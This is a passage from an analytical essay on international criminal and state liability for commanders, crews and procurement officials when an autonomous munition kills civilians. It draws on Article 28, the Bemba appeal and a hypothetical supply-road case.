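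Even that knowledge might not be enough for a conviction. Commanders of large campaigns are nearly always certain that some civilians will die, and the law does not treat every such campaign as an attack on civilians. The Rome Statute also makes disproportionate attacks a crime, but only if the commander knows that the civilian harm will be clearly excessive compared with the military advantage.

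Ohlin expects most cases involving autonomous weapons to be about recklessness rather than deliberate killing. He objects that international law has no equivalent of manslaughter, so a court that convicted a reckless commander would have to use the same label as for someone who set out to massacre civilians. He argues that relying on judges to impose shorter sentences gives them too much discretion, and that the law should define degrees of guilt in advance. His argument is persuasive here, because a separate offence could punish a reckless launch without stretching the word "intent".

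A commander might also argue that a sophisticated weapon made its own decision, but Ohlin shows why this defence would fail. After the Second World War, courts had to deal with leaders who committed crimes through large organisations, and international law came to accept that someone can commit a crime through another person even if that person is also guilty. Ohlin applies the same reasoning to machines. Soldiers may have to treat an advanced enemy weapon as if it had beliefs and aims to predict its movements, but the deploying commander's liability does not depend on whether the weapon really has beliefs or aims.

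### Whether delay excuses the commander

*Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (Malik, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) describes a gap in responsibility that arises because authorisation and attack happen at different times, so a commander can deny having known what the system would do. The paper is about cyber weapons, but the commander on the supply road could likewise say that there was no farmer's truck at two o'clock and nothing left to decide by 2:20.

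The reply is that the blameworthy act is the launch, which a court should judge by what the commander knew then. Someone who leaves a time bomb in a railway station is still guilty if the victims arrive later. In Dobrinja, the judges condemned the decision to fire into a neighbourhood, although they did not find that anyone knew who was in the car park. *Accountability*, a chapter in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and the Law of Armed Conflict*, similarly rejects the claim that autonomy creates an accountability gap.

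This reply works well if recklessness is enough for guilt, but less well under the ICC's standard. In the invented example of a radar-hunting munition with ageing reconnaissance, extending the search from half an hour to two hours raised the risk of a wrong strike from 10 to 26 per cent. The longer search is more dangerous and, if the commander understands the figures, more blameworthy. But 26 per cent is far from virtual certainty, and the commander knows less about what the munition will encounter as the search goes on. A longer search can therefore make the required knowledge very hard to prove, even though it does not make the launch innocent.

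The commander can also incur new liability during the interval. If a working link shows the farmer's family at 2:19 and the commander deliberately lets the munition continue, the commander has made a new decision with full knowledge. Buchan and Tsagourias add that the duty to control a weapon continues after launch.

Buchan and Tsagourias also consider a change of command while the weapon is active, which could easily happen during a nine-hour search. Tribunals have held that a commander is not responsible for crimes that subordinates committed before the commander took charge. Buchan and Tsagourias would still require new commanders to take reasonable steps to prevent a crime if they learn that an active weapon will commit one. The officer going off duty should therefore tell the new commander the weapon's search area, settings and known faults.

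### Why a weapon is not a subordinate

Command responsibility looks promising for these cases because it can reach commanders who did not know of the crimes because of their own neglect. The ICC Forum's *Invited Experts on Responsibility Question* quotes Article 28 of the Rome Statute, which makes military commanders responsible for crimes by "forces" under their effective command and control if the crimes result from a failure to exercise that control properly. The commanders must have known about the crimes or, in the circumstances, "should have known", and must have failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures.

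The Yugoslav tribunal used a narrower test, that the commander "had reason to know". Malik and colleagues recount that its appeals judges, in the case of the Bosnian Croat general Tihomir Blaškić, rejected negligence as a basis for liability. A superior had to have information that gave notice of crimes, and awareness of some risk was not sufficient. Under that test, knowing that a munition sometimes misidentifies trucks might not be enough. Article 28 is broader, but it still applies to a commander's forces.

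Command responsibility usually begins with a crime by a subordinate, and a munition cannot commit a crime because it has no guilty mind. Commanders also have duties to punish offenders and refer them to prosecutors, which they cannot do with a weapon. Christopher Toscano, whom Ohlin quotes, accepts that a weapon is not strictly a subordinate because it is not sentient, but he would still hold commanders responsible for it because they control its use.

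Buchan and Tsagourias take a different view of cyber weapons, comparing them with soldiers, who also make some decisions for themselves within a system of orders and supervision. A commander can instruct a weapon, monitor it, change its settings and withdraw it. They also argue that a "crime" in Article 28 can mean a forbidden act, such as attacking a civilian network, even if the attacker had no guilty mind. The commander would have to correct the weapon's software or take it out of service instead of punishing it.

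Under this approach, commanders could not excuse themselves by saying they didn't understand the technology. They would have to learn the weapon's capabilities and limitations and scrutinise what it reported. Buchan and Tsagourias write that a reasonable commander would not deploy a weapon in surroundings where nobody has tested it or can reliably predict or control it.

Treating a munition as one of a commander's "forces" has much to recommend it as a proposal for new law, but it is a strained reading of Article 28. It extends the term a long way, and the Galić judges repeated the principle that courts must interpret criminal statutes strictly. The approach also depends on effective control, which is weakest when a highly autonomous weapon has no communications link. A new basis of liability would be most useful for such weapons, but Buchan and Tsagourias acknowledge that the law faces serious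 difficulties with them.

### When poor training or supervision could count

The people who operate the weapon are the commander's subordinates, so the commander can be liable for their crimes under ordinary command responsibility. Suppose a crew repeatedly launches munitions at any truck on the road, knowing that many belong to farmers. If this is a war crime, a commander could be liable for receiving reports of it and doing nothing, or for never supervising the crew when the commander should have known.

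Very poor crew training can leave a gap in command responsibility. If nobody taught the operators that the munition can mistake civilian trucks for military ones, they may honestly believe that it strikes only military trucks. They would then lack the guilty mind that the war crime requires. On the usual reading, command responsibility depends on a crime by the crew, so the commander's neglect of training would in effect remove the basis for punishing that neglect. Buchan and Tsagourias' broader definition of a crime would close this gap.

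Prosecutors may also have to show that better training would have made a difference, because Article 28 refers to crimes committed "as a result of" the commander's failure. According to Buchan and Tsagourias, ICC judges have disagreed about what this means. Some looked for a high probability that the crimes would not have happened if the commander had acted properly, while others thought no causal link was necessary.

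### Bemba and reasonable measures

The ICC's best-known decision on a commander's duty to act is its 2018 judgment on Jean-Pierre Bemba. He led a Congolese armed movement whose troops murdered, raped and pillaged in the neighbouring Central African Republic in 2002 and 2003. Bemba was elsewhere for most of the operation, but he visited once, set up inquiries and had some soldiers tried for pillaging. The trial judges considered these measures grossly inadequate, convicted him in 2016 and sentenced him to 18 years. They listed other steps he could have taken, including proper training in the law of war and adequate supervision.

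The appeals judges acquitted Bemba by three votes to two. According to the ICC's *Summary of the Appeal Judgment* (2018), the majority found that the trial judges had paid too little attention to the difficulties he faced as a remote commander with troops in a foreign country, and had blamed him for the poor results of inquiries simply because he had started them.

In the full judgment, the ICC (2018) explained that commanders need not take every conceivable measure. They may weigh a measure's benefits against its drawbacks and choose the least disruptive one that can reasonably be expected to prevent or repress the crimes. The majority warned against hindsight. Judges must identify a concrete measure that was available and that a reasonably diligent commander would have taken. They cannot simply compare the crimes with a list of things the commander might have done.

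The two dissenting judges thought Bemba had extensive power over his troops and had received consistent information about continuing crimes. They noted that he could not point to any investigation he had tried and found impossible. Amnesty International's *Making Sense of Command Responsibility* also criticised the majority's explanations. The vote was narrow, so the decision is an uncertain guide to future cases, but its demand for a concrete measure is sensible.

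For a crew that attacks farmers' trucks, such a measure might be requiring a second officer to approve each launch, even if grounding every munition would be safer. Saying only that the commander should have "trained the crew better" would be too vague. Prosecutors would have to name the missing lesson, show that someone could have taught it in time, and explain how it would have prevented the crime.

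The majority also held that commanders are not at fault for failing to do what they had no power to do. A commander with no link to a munition could cite this, but Bemba's case did not involve choosing a weapon that could not be stopped. If a weapon with a recall link was available and suitable, the commander had the power to choose it.

### Three commanders on the supply road

Suppose three commanders, on different days, each launch one munition over the supply road, and each munition kills a farmer's family. In the first two cases, a test report shows that the latest software matches half of the farmers' trucks it detects to its target profile. The first commander reads the report and launches over a busy road anyway. The second never asks for it. The third is well trained and checks the test results, the traffic and the settings, but the munition has a fault that nobody has found.

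The table gives the likely results. It assumes that a weapon is not a subordinate.

| Commander | Charge of launching, on the ICTY's reading of Additional Protocol I | Charge of launching, on the ICC's reading of the Rome Statute | Command responsibility under Article 28 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knew of the fault | Probably guilty, if the commander accepted the risk to civilians | Probably not guilty, unless civilian deaths were virtually certain | Only if the crew also committed a crime |
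| Never asked | Probably not guilty, if this was only negligence | Not guilty | "Should have known" fits, but only if the crew committed a crime |
| Trained well and met a surprise | Not guilty | Not guilty | Not guilty |

The commander who knew of the risk is the easiest to blame. Reloading the tested software or leaving the farmland out of the search area would have taken little effort, and a court could name either as a concrete precaution. The case would be harder to prove if the commander had tried to reduce the risk, for example by launching when few farmers were around.

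A commander who never asked may escape both charges, which is troubling because asking would have taken so little effort. The judges in the Hostages case refused to let generals use their own dereliction as a defence. That ruling would help prosecutors, but those generals had a duty to control the troops in their territory. The argument for recklessness is much stronger if the commander suspected a fault and avoided the report to remain ignorant. Without evidence of this, a criminal court may treat a commander who read the warning more harshly than one who never opened it.

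Armies can partly correct this with their own rules. If they required anyone launching the weapon to sign for the current test report first, that person would find it difficult to claim ignorance. They can also discipline carelessness that is not a war crime, as when the US Army board recommended a reprimand after the second Patriot shootdown. But a reprimand is a light penalty for killing a family, and it may go to someone whose superiors provided poor training.

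The well-trained commander should not be guilty under any of these standards, because a reasonable person with the same information would have launched too. Buchan and Tsagourias also accept that commanders are not liable if they assessed the information reasonably but reached the wrong conclusion. The commander loses this protection after learning that the munition has struck a farmer's truck for no known reason, because launching another one over the same road would mean accepting a known danger.

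### Making procurement officials answer

In the third case, an engineer might have predicted the fault, or an official might have approved the munition without a test that would have found it. Chris Jenks and Heather Roff, in *AI Enabled Weapons*, propose "acquisition accountability" for such cases. They argue that commanders cannot meet the "should have known" standard for AI-enabled weapons that carry out varied tasks. In their view, if a weapon's violations were objectively foreseeable when officials reviewed and approved it, those officials should face criminal liability rather than the commander.

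This would put responsibility on the people best placed to find a design fault. It would also give them a reason to insist on proper tests, and few of them have such a reason under existing criminal law. Buchan and Tsagourias think command responsibility would not normally cover manufacturers, developers and those who authorise a weapon for military use, because they do not exercise effective command over it in a particular operation.

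The proposal goes too far if it always excuses the commander. When officials could have foreseen a fault and the commander also knew of it, as in the first case, both should answer for it. Officials should answer for error rates and failures that testing could have revealed, and the commander for using the weapon where those errors were likely to kill people.

Objective foreseeability is also a negligence standard. Negligence is not enough to convict someone of most war crimes, so the proposal would need new law. Officials might respond by testing more thoroughly, but they might also write so many warnings that commanders couldn't tell which mattered.

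Jenks and Roff also want armies to teach the circumstances, surroundings and levels of risk in which commanders may use a system, as well as how to operate it. The training should be widespread enough that other officers can judge whether a colleague acted reasonably. A "reasonable commander" standard means little if hardly any commanders understand the weapon. If every officer learns that the munition performs badly near farms, one who launches it there cannot plausibly claim that nobody could have known.

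Training many people the same way can also spread a mistake. Before 2003, Patriot crews learned to trust their system and fire early, so a court that compared them only with their peers would have found them reasonable. Judges should also ask whether the training took account of test results and earlier accidents. If it did not, the fault lies mainly with those who designed and approved it, and the commander's ignorance is easier to excuse.

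### The state's own responsibility

A state can be responsible even when no individual is guilty of a crime. Malik and colleagues explain that under Article 4 of the international articles on state responsibility, the conduct of a state's organs counts as the state's own. Armed forces are organs of the state, so it doesn't matter whether a commander or a munition selected the farmer's truck. The victims' side must still show that the attack broke international law, but not that any particular officer had a guilty mind. This could help when the commander never asked for the report, or when the mistakes were spread among testers, instructors and officers. Malik and colleagues also cite Rebecca Crootof's proposal for "war torts", which would make states answer for serious harm by autonomous weapons without requiring a criminal conviction. Claims can be hard to prove in practice because the state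 usually holds the test reports, launch orders and software records, and may keep them secret. The farmer's surviving relatives may also have no court where they can sue the state.
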